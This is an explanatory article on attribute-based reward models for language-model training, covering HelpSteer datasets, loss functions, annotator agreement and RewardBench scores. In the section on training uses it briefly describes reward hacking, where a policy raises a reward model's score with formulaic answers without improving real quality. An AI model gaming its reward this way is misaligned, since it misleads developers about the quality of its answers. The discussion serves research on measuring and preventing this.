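# Attribute-Based Reward Models: Combining Several Human-Preference Dimensions into One Score

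## Reward models and why they need a single score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to predict how people would judge that answer. AI developers need one because a language model in training can write millions of answers, far more than anybody could pay people to read. Most reward models return a single overall score. An attribute-based reward model first scores the answer on several named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then uses a rule to combine those scores into one. This lets people see why an answer scored well and change the balance between the qualities without collecting new judgements. It also makes clear that somebody has to decide how much each quality counts, which a single overall score hides.

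### From human judgements to a training signal

After its initial training, a language model can predict text but has no particular tendency to answer a question well, or at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to instill that tendency. The process starts with annotators, who read a prompt and two answers and either say which answer they prefer or rate each one on a scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators did both. Usually three to five people per task rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as worthless, but they could not call a tie.

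Developers then fit the reward model to these judgements. They take an existing language model and replace the output layer that predicts words with a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the finished answer into a number. Training adjusts the network until its numbers are as consistent as possible with the annotators' judgements.

The finished reward model can then train another language model, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write the goal in the usual form:

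$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the policy's answer and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ differs from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy draws $n$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. A larger $n$ makes the selection stricter. Zhang and colleagues used values of $n$ up to 405, where the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives a KL divergence of about 5 from the original model. The scored answers can also be used for training. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers,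 and trained the policy to favour the higher-scoring one.

All of these uses favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, for instance by writing formulaic answers that the model overrates. Best-of-n sampling can do this too, because the more answers a policy draws, the more likely one is to score well by mistake. Researchers usually look for hacking with a "gold" reward model, a more reliable one that is not used in training. If the training score rises while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

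### Fitting the score: pairs or ratings

Where annotators have picked a winner from each pair, developers use Bradley-Terry training, named after the two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. It assumes that the probability of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

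$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 3.5 and another 2.0. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model in effect predicts that people will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. If the annotators did prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or 0.20. If they preferred the second, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, or 1.70, and training will push strongly to lower the first score and raise the second.

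Regression training uses the ratings themselves. For each answer it penalises the squared distance between the predicted scores and the human ones, added up over however many qualities $k$ the annotators rated:

$$L = \sum_k \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

For the same two answers, the model predicts helpfulness scores of 3.5 and 2.0, while the annotators gave 4 and 1. The squared errors are 0.25 and 1.00, which average 0.625. Bradley-Terry training would change these predictions only slightly, because the order is right and the gap is comfortable. Regression training would still lower the weaker answer's score, which is one point too high.

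Ratings therefore show how good each answer is, which a bare choice leaves out. They are also coarse, so two answers can both earn a 3 for helpfulness even though everyone who reads them prefers the same one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores do not carry over between prompts

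The Bradley-Terry loss has a blind spot, which Wang and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer2*. Take any function $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. The loss contains only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and there the addition cancels:

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + f(x) - r(x,y_r) - f(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

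In the example, adding 10 to both scores turns 3.5 and 2.0 into 13.5 and 12.0, but the difference is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. A model could therefore add 10 to its scores on chemistry questions and subtract 3 on requests for poems, and no number of within-prompt comparisons would correct it. This means an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Regression training prevents these shifts because it fits the scores to ratings on a fixed scale. Predicting 13.5 and 12.0 for answers rated 4 and 1 would raise the average squared error from 0.625 to about 106.

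The per-prompt offsets $f(x)$ in Bradley-Terry scores don't affect best-of-n sampling, since every candidate answers the same prompt. Wang and colleagues hold that they make policy training harder. The offsets are harmless in the exact training objective, because $f(x)$ adds the same amount to the expected reward whatever the policy writes. But real algorithms estimate that reward from small batches, and offsets that vary between prompts add noise unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline for each prompt. The offsets cause the clearest problem when someone applies a fixed cut-off, such as discarding every training example that scores below 3, because the cut-off means something different on each prompt.

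Absolute ratings avoid the problem only to the extent that annotators use the scale consistently, so that a 3 for a poem and a 3 for a summary indicate roughly the same satisfaction. This consistency is fairly hard to achieve across a large group of annotators.

### Why there has to be one number

Suppose a user asks what the capital of Australia is. One answer is four fluent paragraphs in favor of Sydney, and the other is the single word "Canberra". On a scale from 0 to 4, annotators might give the long answer 0 for correctness and 4 for verbosity, and give the short answer the reverse.

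Correctness and verbosity are attributes, meaning named qualities on which people or a reward model rate an answer. The ratings are called attribute scores. When each of two answers is ahead on one attribute, the separate scores don't determine which answer is better overall. Best-of-n sampling has to keep one answer, so it needs a further rule to choose between them. The answers can be ranked without such a rule only if one is at least as good as the other on every attribute, in which case the attributes don't conflict.

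Policy training also needs a single number. Each training step moves the policy's parameters in one direction, which the algorithm chooses to increase a single quantity. Making the long answer more probable takes probability away from other answers, including the short one. So every step trades length against correctness at some rate, even if nobody chose that rate.

The simplest way to choose it is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

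$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

A set of weights that says how much each attribute counts for a given user or purpose is a preference mixture. Three mixtures give three different verdicts on the Australian answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Verbosity | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Short and right | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

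With equal weights the answers tie at 2.0, and the tie shows what the reduction destroys. Nobody who sees only the 2.0 can tell whether the answer was false or merely terse. A policy that learns from it gets the same encouragement for both answers, and no hint of which fault to mend. (Few people would want the last column, but a reward model that has picked up a taste for length behaves much as if it used those weights.)

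Annotators asked for one overall preference still have to weigh attributes against each other. An annotator who picks "Canberra" has weighed correctness against length without recording how, so the reward model has to infer the weighting from the choices alone and may get it wrong. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, and Wang and colleagues argue in *HelpSteer2* that a model trained only on choices can mistake length for quality, while one that must also predict verbosity has a chance to tell the two apart. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Skill-RM* that single-score models compress complex evidence into an opaque figure. Their system judges an answer criterion by criterion but still has to produce one reward or one choice.

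Researchers moved quickly from overall preferences to separate ratings for each attribute. The 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI papers that made RLHF standard fitted one score to people's overall preferences. In 2023 NVIDIA published SteerLM, a method for conditioning a language model on attribute values, and then HelpSteer, a public dataset with human ratings on five attributes. Other groups had GPT-4 do the rating, which was cheaper, though OpenAI's terms restricted commercial use of the results. By June 2024 two attribute-based models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model and the much smaller ArmoRM, were near the top of the main public ranking. The NVIDIA model was fitted to the HelpSteer2 ratings, while ArmoRM predicts 19 separate objectives, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). A few months later NVIDIA's researchers added pairwise preferences back in because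 they had found that these worked best in combination with ratings.

### RewardBench and its successor

The ranking was RewardBench, a test that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024. The paper, *RewardBench* (2024), describes 2,985 trios, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. They fall into four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat comparisons, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. According to Ai2's launch post, *RewardBench*, a reward model gets a trio right if it scores the chosen answer higher. The overall result is the average of the four categories, and guessing would score about 50%.

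RewardBench checks only how a model ranks two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores therefore doesn't affect the result, and accurate attribute scores help only if they improve the ranking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared training methods using the same base model, prompts and answers. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, while regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. Plain Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5, or 92.7 when strong preferences counted for more than slight ones. Their best model, trained first by regression on helpfulness and then with Bradley-Terry, scored 94.1. These gaps are small. On this test, at least, the extra attributes gave insight into the answers but did not improve accuracy.

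That score of 94.1 was the highest among more than 140 models in October 2024, but it and the other 2024 scores are now out of date. ArmoRM, which scored 90.8 in June 2024, had fallen to 24th place by September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The leading models scored in the mid-nineties, which left the test little room to separate them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains that include factuality and precise instruction following. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 76.5, down from 95.0.

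Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that returns a single score, led Malik and colleagues' table at 84.1. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 85.0 for Skill-RM, in which a general language model follows a written evaluation procedure and consults checklists and tools as needed. The same language model scored 81.1 when simply asked to judge, and Skill-RM reached 86.0 when given reference material for each question. Skill-RM breaks quality into parts, but it leads Skywork's single-score model by only about a point and needs much more computation per answer, so these results don't settle whether to break quality into parts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 models, lists RewardBench 2 as not saturated.

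RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores are a better guide to some uses of a reward model than to others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks, and the results correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies. Even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy if the two were built on different base models. For the original RewardBench, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores went with worse results after training.

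Newer reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge show a similar gap. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy that learned from a tuned judge of this kind peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy that learned from the untuned judge was at 542. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy that learned from the tuned judge stayed ahead throughout.

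## What an attribute is and how people rate it

A reward model learns attributes from human ratings, so a word like "coherence" means whatever the annotators took it to mean. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, the instructions that annotators worked from are public. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, set out five attributes, each with a scale from 0 to 4 and a written description of every level. In condensed form:

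| Attribute | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | A mix of right and wrong, perhaps with gaps | No errors and nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Some contradictions or confusing passages | Clear and consistent throughout |
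| Complexity | Language a child can follow | Language for a high school graduate | Language of a specialist, such as a lawyer or engineer |
| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Average length for the request | Especially long, wordy or detailed |

An attribute's name only roughly describes what annotators rate. Correctness, for example, covers completeness as well as truth. In one worked example for annotators, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and the answer merely copies the passage's first sentence. The answer scores 1 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 0 for helpfulness, even though the copied sentence contains no error.

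Complexity is also ambiguous. In the body of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe it as intellectual depth, but the scale is mostly about vocabulary and sentence structure, so a shallow answer full of jargon could score high. Verbosity is rated relative to what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings. Padding and rich detail both raise the verbosity rating, regardless of merit.

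### Verdict, quality and style

Helpfulness is an overall judgment of the answer. Wang and colleagues call it an "overall quality rating" in the guidelines for HelpSteer2, the 2024 successor to HelpSteer. Correctness and coherence are components of quality, and more of either is better, other things being equal. Complexity and verbosity describe style, and neither a high nor a low score is better in itself. An answer about heart valves with a complexity of 4 suits a cardiologist but is too hard for a ten-year-old.

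An example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how style affects the helpfulness rating. A user gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence stating that there are no religious comments is equally correct and coherent, but it gets 2 for verbosity and only 3 for helpfulness because the user wanted one word. A user who asked for a travel guide would be annoyed by an answer that was too short, so no fixed weight on verbosity can be right for both users.

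### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

For HelpSteer, NVIDIA's contractor Scale AI recruited about 200 annotators in the United States, who took a training course and then a test on 35 sample answers. An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, many of which asked it to summarise, rewrite or extract facts from a supplied text. Annotators rated each answer on its own instead of comparing it with the others. Wang and colleagues preferred this partly to limit cost, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, while the number of ratings grows in proportion to it. After quality checks, the dataset held 37,120 rated answers. Only one person rated each answer, so the dataset can't be used to measure agreement between annotators.

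HelpSteer2 kept the five attributes but changed much of how the data was collected. Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each answer, drawn from about 1,000 annotators, again all in the United States. If the three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, which brought the average to 3.41 ratings per answer. Annotators saw two answers to the same prompt one after the other, to help them score consistently. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and the answers came from a much wider range of models than before. The guidelines added a pass-or-fail safety check and checkboxes for particular faults, such as missing information or failing to challenge a false premise. The researchers and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. The dataset is smaller than the first, with 21,362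 answers to 10,681 prompts, because each prompt had two answers instead of four.

The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one annotator gave $i$ and another gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that would arise by chance if each kept to their usual mix of scores but paid no attention to the answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement rose in two stages:

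| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this rise reflects better rating. The researchers and Scale AI settled unclear cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. The rest comes from selection. Scale AI removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and the researchers kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each step contributed.

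Agreement on coherence stayed low throughout, probably in part because the answers averaged 3.64 out of 4. When almost every answer earns a 4, raters often agree by chance, and the few real disagreements weigh heavily on the agreement score. That can't explain complexity, where agreement ended up just as low but the average rating was 1.70. People seem to find it harder to agree on how sophisticated an answer's language is than on whether the answer is right.

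### What happens to disagreement

Suppose three annotators rate an answer 1, 3 and 4 for helpfulness. The highest and lowest ratings are more than 2 points apart, so two more people rate it, and they give 1 and 4. Only the three closest ratings, 3, 4 and 4, are used. They average 3.67, which easily passes the final filter, while all five average 2.6. The dataset therefore records a good answer with little disagreement, even though two of the five annotators thought it was nearly worthless.

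This does no harm if the two people were wrong, and there is some evidence that such people often are. NVIDIA's researchers inspected early annotations for HelpSteer3, the next dataset in the series, and found that lone dissenters tended to be mistaken. Filtering also helps on the benchmarks. *HelpSteer2-Preference* applied the same kind of filter to pairwise preferences, and agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Its reward model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filtered data, 92.7 with the most disputed pairs put back, and 92.3 when it was also trained on every annotation instead of the closest three.

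I wouldn't put much weight on the benchmark result, though, because RewardBench has exactly one right answer for each pair.

A dataset would not score higher on such a test for accurately recording a split in opinion. Wang and colleagues accept that differences between annotators can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and they chose the 2-point limit as a compromise.

Filtering is easier to defend for some attributes than for others. If two people disagree about whether an answer is factually correct, at least one of them is usually wrong. Helpfulness is an overall judgment, so two careful readers can agree that an answer is accurate but long-winded and still disagree about how useful it is. The final filter works on helpfulness, so it removes many of the cases that would show how people's priorities differ. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to serve more than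 one set of preferences, because the remaining data is closer to the consensus of American contractors who followed one set of guidelines.

### Whether the attributes are separate

Five scores carry more information than one only if they can move independently. The correlations with helpfulness suggest that one of them hardly does:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
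| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. For correctness and helpfulness, that share is about 73% in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2.

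Wang and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts helpfulness in HelpSteer from the other four attributes. It explained 73.0% of the variance, and correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). They describe the result as a comprehensive account of what makes answers helpful, although coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 of a percentage point. Each of these three makes a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 answers even a tiny effect is significant.

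The definitions account for some of this overlap. An answer that doesn't attempt the task gets 0 for correctness and would get 0 for helpfulness for the same reason. The same person also gives both ratings, so an annotator who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. Because of the overlap, a weighted sum that rewards both attributes largely counts one judgement twice.

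Some of the missing 27% must be noise, since each HelpSteer rating came from one person, and the first HelpSteer2 ratings show how much individuals can differ. The higher figure for HelpSteer2, where the ratings are filtered averages, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the answers changed as well. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models write coherently nearly all the time, so how helpful an answer is depends on whether it is correct. The HelpSteer2 scores for correctness and helpfulness are also more spread out, which tends to raise a correlation.

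Another part could be qualities that the four attributes leave out. The two answers about the pop song had equal correctness and coherence but differed in how well they followed the request for a one-word reply. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators also had to write down why they preferred one answer, and Wang and colleagues had a language model classify 6,618 of these explanations. It classified 61.4% as discussing correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Many mentioned related qualities, such as how informative (63.7%) or relevant (36.7%) the answer was. Only 5.9% mentioned matters of manner, such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, so tone probably isn't a large part of the missing 27%, at least among these annotators. But they had been told to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and people without such instructions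 might care more about tone.

The last possibility is that the attributes affect helpfulness nonlinearly. If people prefer answers of medium length, helpfulness rises with verbosity up to a point and then falls, and the two trends can cancel out in the correlation. Wang and colleagues see the low correlation of 0.060 between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 as an advantage, because a reward model trained on such data is less likely to learn to treat length as quality. That seems right, but annotators may still have cared a lot about whether an answer was the right length.

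### Labels from volunteers and from GPT-4

For Open Assistant, released in April 2023, volunteers around the world wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages. Their labels include quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. According to Wang and colleagues, quality, the closest equivalent of helpfulness, has a correlation of 0.343 with creativity and −0.099 with humour. They conclude that creativity and humour do little to explain what makes an answer good, and that humour can detract from an answer, for example in a business setting.

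The low correlations also have an advantage that the paper doesn't mention. A user can ask for more or less humour without changing the quality of the answer very much. Correctness and helpfulness are harder to separate, because HelpSteer has few answers that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect, from which a model could learn the difference. An attribute that explains the verdict well is, almost by definition, hard to adjust separately from it.

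UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human raters, which made it possible to label far more answers than HelpSteer did. It has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4 rated every answer for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, with a short explanation for each rating. A reward model trained on these ratings may learn GPT-4's judgement, including its mistakes. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-4 picked the better answer only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, and that it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

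A comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that such preferences carry over. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from Skywork whose training data included GPT-4 judgements. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on the harder chat comparisons where humans had decided the right answer, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided it.

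All these criticisms come from NVIDIA, which was promoting a rival dataset, and the original HelpSteer did worst in NVIDIA's own tests. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four human-rated datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, 73.9 for HH-RLHF (Anthropic's set of plain preferences) and 66.1 for HelpSteer. HelpSteer has the same five attributes as HelpSteer2, so careful definitions weren't enough. HelpSteer2's better result could come from its extra annotators, more realistic prompts or more varied answers, but the experiment doesn't separate these. ArmoRM, which learned partly from GPT-4's labels, reached 90.8 with a much smaller model.

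### What HelpSteer3 collects instead

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA replaced the five ratings with two to ten sentences of written feedback. They argue that fixed attributes are too coarse to act on. A low correctness score, for example, doesn't show where the mistake is, which is a serious drawback if the answer runs to thousands of words. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries wrote feedback on 81,642 answers, and a separate group of annotators used it to rewrite 14,461 of them. The feedback had to open with an overall judgment of the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, but the researchers no longer collected ratings for the other four attributes.

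The companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 comparisons between two answers. Annotators said which answer was better and by how much, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. Wang and colleagues recruited specialists for much of the work: people with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. Agreement between annotators was 0.890, again after the researchers kept the three closest judgements and removed pairs with large disagreements, some of which they considered "overly subjective".

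Dropping the attributes fits the team's earlier finding that ratings of helpfulness alone trained a slightly better reward model than ratings of all five attributes. But it has a drawback for code. The instructions asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and all of this went into one preference. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons did poorly on two tests of code where only correctness counts, scoring 65.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attention to style is the cause. Separate ratings for correctness and style would have let a developer give style less weight for these tests, which a single preference doesn't allow.

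Length was again a problem. The reward model trained on the English comparisons scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual comparisons, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. HelpSteer's verbosity ratings were meant to prevent this confusion of length with quality, but nobody has tested whether they would have done so here.

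The written reasons could in principle make up for the missing ratings, since they often mention the same qualities. They are harder to use because annotators may praise an answer's clarity without giving it a number, and if they don't mention clarity, we can't tell whether they noticed it. Skill-RM, the 2026 system that judges answers with written procedures and checklists, also moves away from a fixed list of attributes, but it does so when judging an answer and doesn't need new human ratings.

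## How a reward model predicts several attributes, and whether the predictions mean what they say

Annotators can rate a few tens of thousands of answers, so the reward model has to predict the rating they would have given every other answer on each attribute. In the earliest NVIDIA design, *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a language model reads a prompt and an answer and then writes out the ratings as text. Dong and colleagues trained this model, which they called the attribute prediction model, on human ratings and then used it to label other datasets, as *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) explains. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which borrows the SteerLM notation, lists attributes in the form "label:level", so a serious and accurate answer might get "quality:4, humor:0".

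Writing the values as text needs no new components, but the usual training loss for text suits ratings badly because it ignores how far a wrong rating is from the right one. Suppose annotators gave an answer 4 for correctness and the model puts 40% of its probability on "4". The loss is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92, whether the other 60% is on "3" or on "0". The squared error of the model's average prediction differs between these cases. It is 0.36 in the first, where the average is 3.4, and 5.76 in the second, where the average is 1.6. The model also writes the values in sequence, so a mistake in the first can affect the rest.

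### One output for each attribute

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues switched to regression and found that it worked better. They took the last hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes once it has read the whole answer, and added a separate output layer for each attribute. This layer is called an attribute head. If $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state, head $k$ computes

$$r_k(x,y) = a_k^{\top} h(x,y) + b_k$$

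where $a_k$ is a list of learned weights and $b_k$ is a constant. Their predictor had nine heads on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. Five heads predicted the HelpSteer attributes, and four predicted the quality, humour, toxicity and creativity labels from Open Assistant. A 70-billion-parameter predictor brought little benefit.

The heads are tiny. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each has about 8,000 weights, and everything else is shared. A weighted sum of such heads is also just another head:

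$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \Big(\sum_k w_k a_k\Big)^{\top} h + \sum_k w_k b_k$$

Once the weights are fixed, a five-attribute reward model has the same form as a single-score model, so it is no more flexible in how it scores answers. The extra ratings can still help by improving the shared hidden state during training, or by letting someone change the weights later.

Because training fits the heads to ratings, their predictions mostly stay between 0 and 4. By contrast, the best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave the RewardBench answers scores from −33.50 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. With either kind of model, scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one more token.

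A head can have low training error without having learned its own attribute. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings are so closely correlated that a "correctness" head could just predict rescaled helpfulness ratings and still look accurate.

### Predicting the spread of ratings

Squared error has another limitation, which is that it pushes each prediction towards the average. If half of all readers would give an answer 4 and the other half 0, the best single prediction is 2, the same as for an answer that everybody finds mediocre. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicted several points of the distribution instead. For a quantile $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a rating $s$ and a prediction $q$, the loss is

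$$\ell_\tau(s,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(s-q) & \text{if } s \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-s) & \text{if } s < q \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, while predicting one point too high adds only 0.1. Training therefore raises the prediction until about 90% of ratings fall below it. Dorka fitted 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of ArmoRM's 19 attributes. The resulting 361 small linear models all take the hidden state of one frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model as input. A small network called a gate then uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute.

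This model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, which has a similar design but predicts one value per attribute. The frozen Bradley-Terry model underneath scored 83.6 with its original output. The gain over that score can't all be credited to the attributes, because the gate was also trained on ten preference datasets.

The training data can't fully support Dorka's use of the distribution to represent disagreement between people. HelpSteer, one of the main sources, has only one rating per answer, so the model can only learn how ratings vary across answers that it represents similarly. That variation mixes disagreement between people with differences between answers that the model doesn't capture. Dorka lists training on raw, conflicting labels as future work.

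The model combines the attributes' distributions by taking the weighted average of their 5% quantiles, then of their 10% quantiles, and so on. This is also a problem, because it is correct only if the attributes rise and fall together. Suppose some readers give an answer 4 for detail and 0 for clarity, and the rest give it 0 for detail and 4 for clarity. With equal weights, every reader's total is 2, but the averaged quantiles still run from 0 to 4.

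Dorka used the distribution to train a cautious policy, replacing the average of the score $r$ with the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$, where a larger $\lambda$ penalises low scores more heavily. With $\lambda = 1$, a guaranteed score of 2 gives −0.14, while an even chance of 0 or 4 gives −0.51. The cautious policy scored higher than an ordinary one at the low quantiles and about the same on average. But Dorka evaluated both policies only with the reward model used to train them, so it's unclear whether people would have noticed fewer bad answers.

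### What the extra attributes add to a single score

The cleanest comparison of these training methods is the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same pool of prompts and answers. The RewardBench results break down by category as follows:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
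| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, from scratch | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

"Scaled" refers to how the loss uses the strength of a preference. Annotators marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. An earlier method subtracts $m$ from the gap between the two scores, so the model has to push strongly preferred answers further apart. Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by $m$ instead:

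$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

For a pair with $m = 3$ where the model scores the preferred answer one point higher, the subtracting version gives a loss of 2.13, a heavy penalty for a correct ranking, while the scaled version gives 0.94. Extrapolation needs no further training. It extends the change in parameters from the helpfulness model to the finished one in the same direction, by a factor that Wang and colleagues found by search.

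The five-attribute model came last in this table, even though Wang and colleagues chose its attribute weights by searching for the best result on RewardBench itself. Its deficit of 0.6 points is too small to show that the extra attributes do harm. With 2,985 test pairs and accuracy near 93%, sampling error alone is about half a point, and the five-attribute model was ahead by 1.3 points on the harder chat comparisons. But the extra attributes show no sign of improving the overall score, which makes sense because helpfulness is already the annotator's overall verdict.

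Preferences did add something. When Wang and colleagues converted the old helpfulness ratings into pairs and continued training on those, the model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 it started from. The new preference judgements raised it to 93.7. The order mattered too, since regression on helpfulness after Bradley-Terry training reached only 92.2. One likely reason is that Bradley-Terry scores can run as low as −35, so training on ratings from 0 to 4 begins with enormous errors. (Zhang and colleagues later trained a single score and attribute heads together on one network, mainly to resist reward hacking.)

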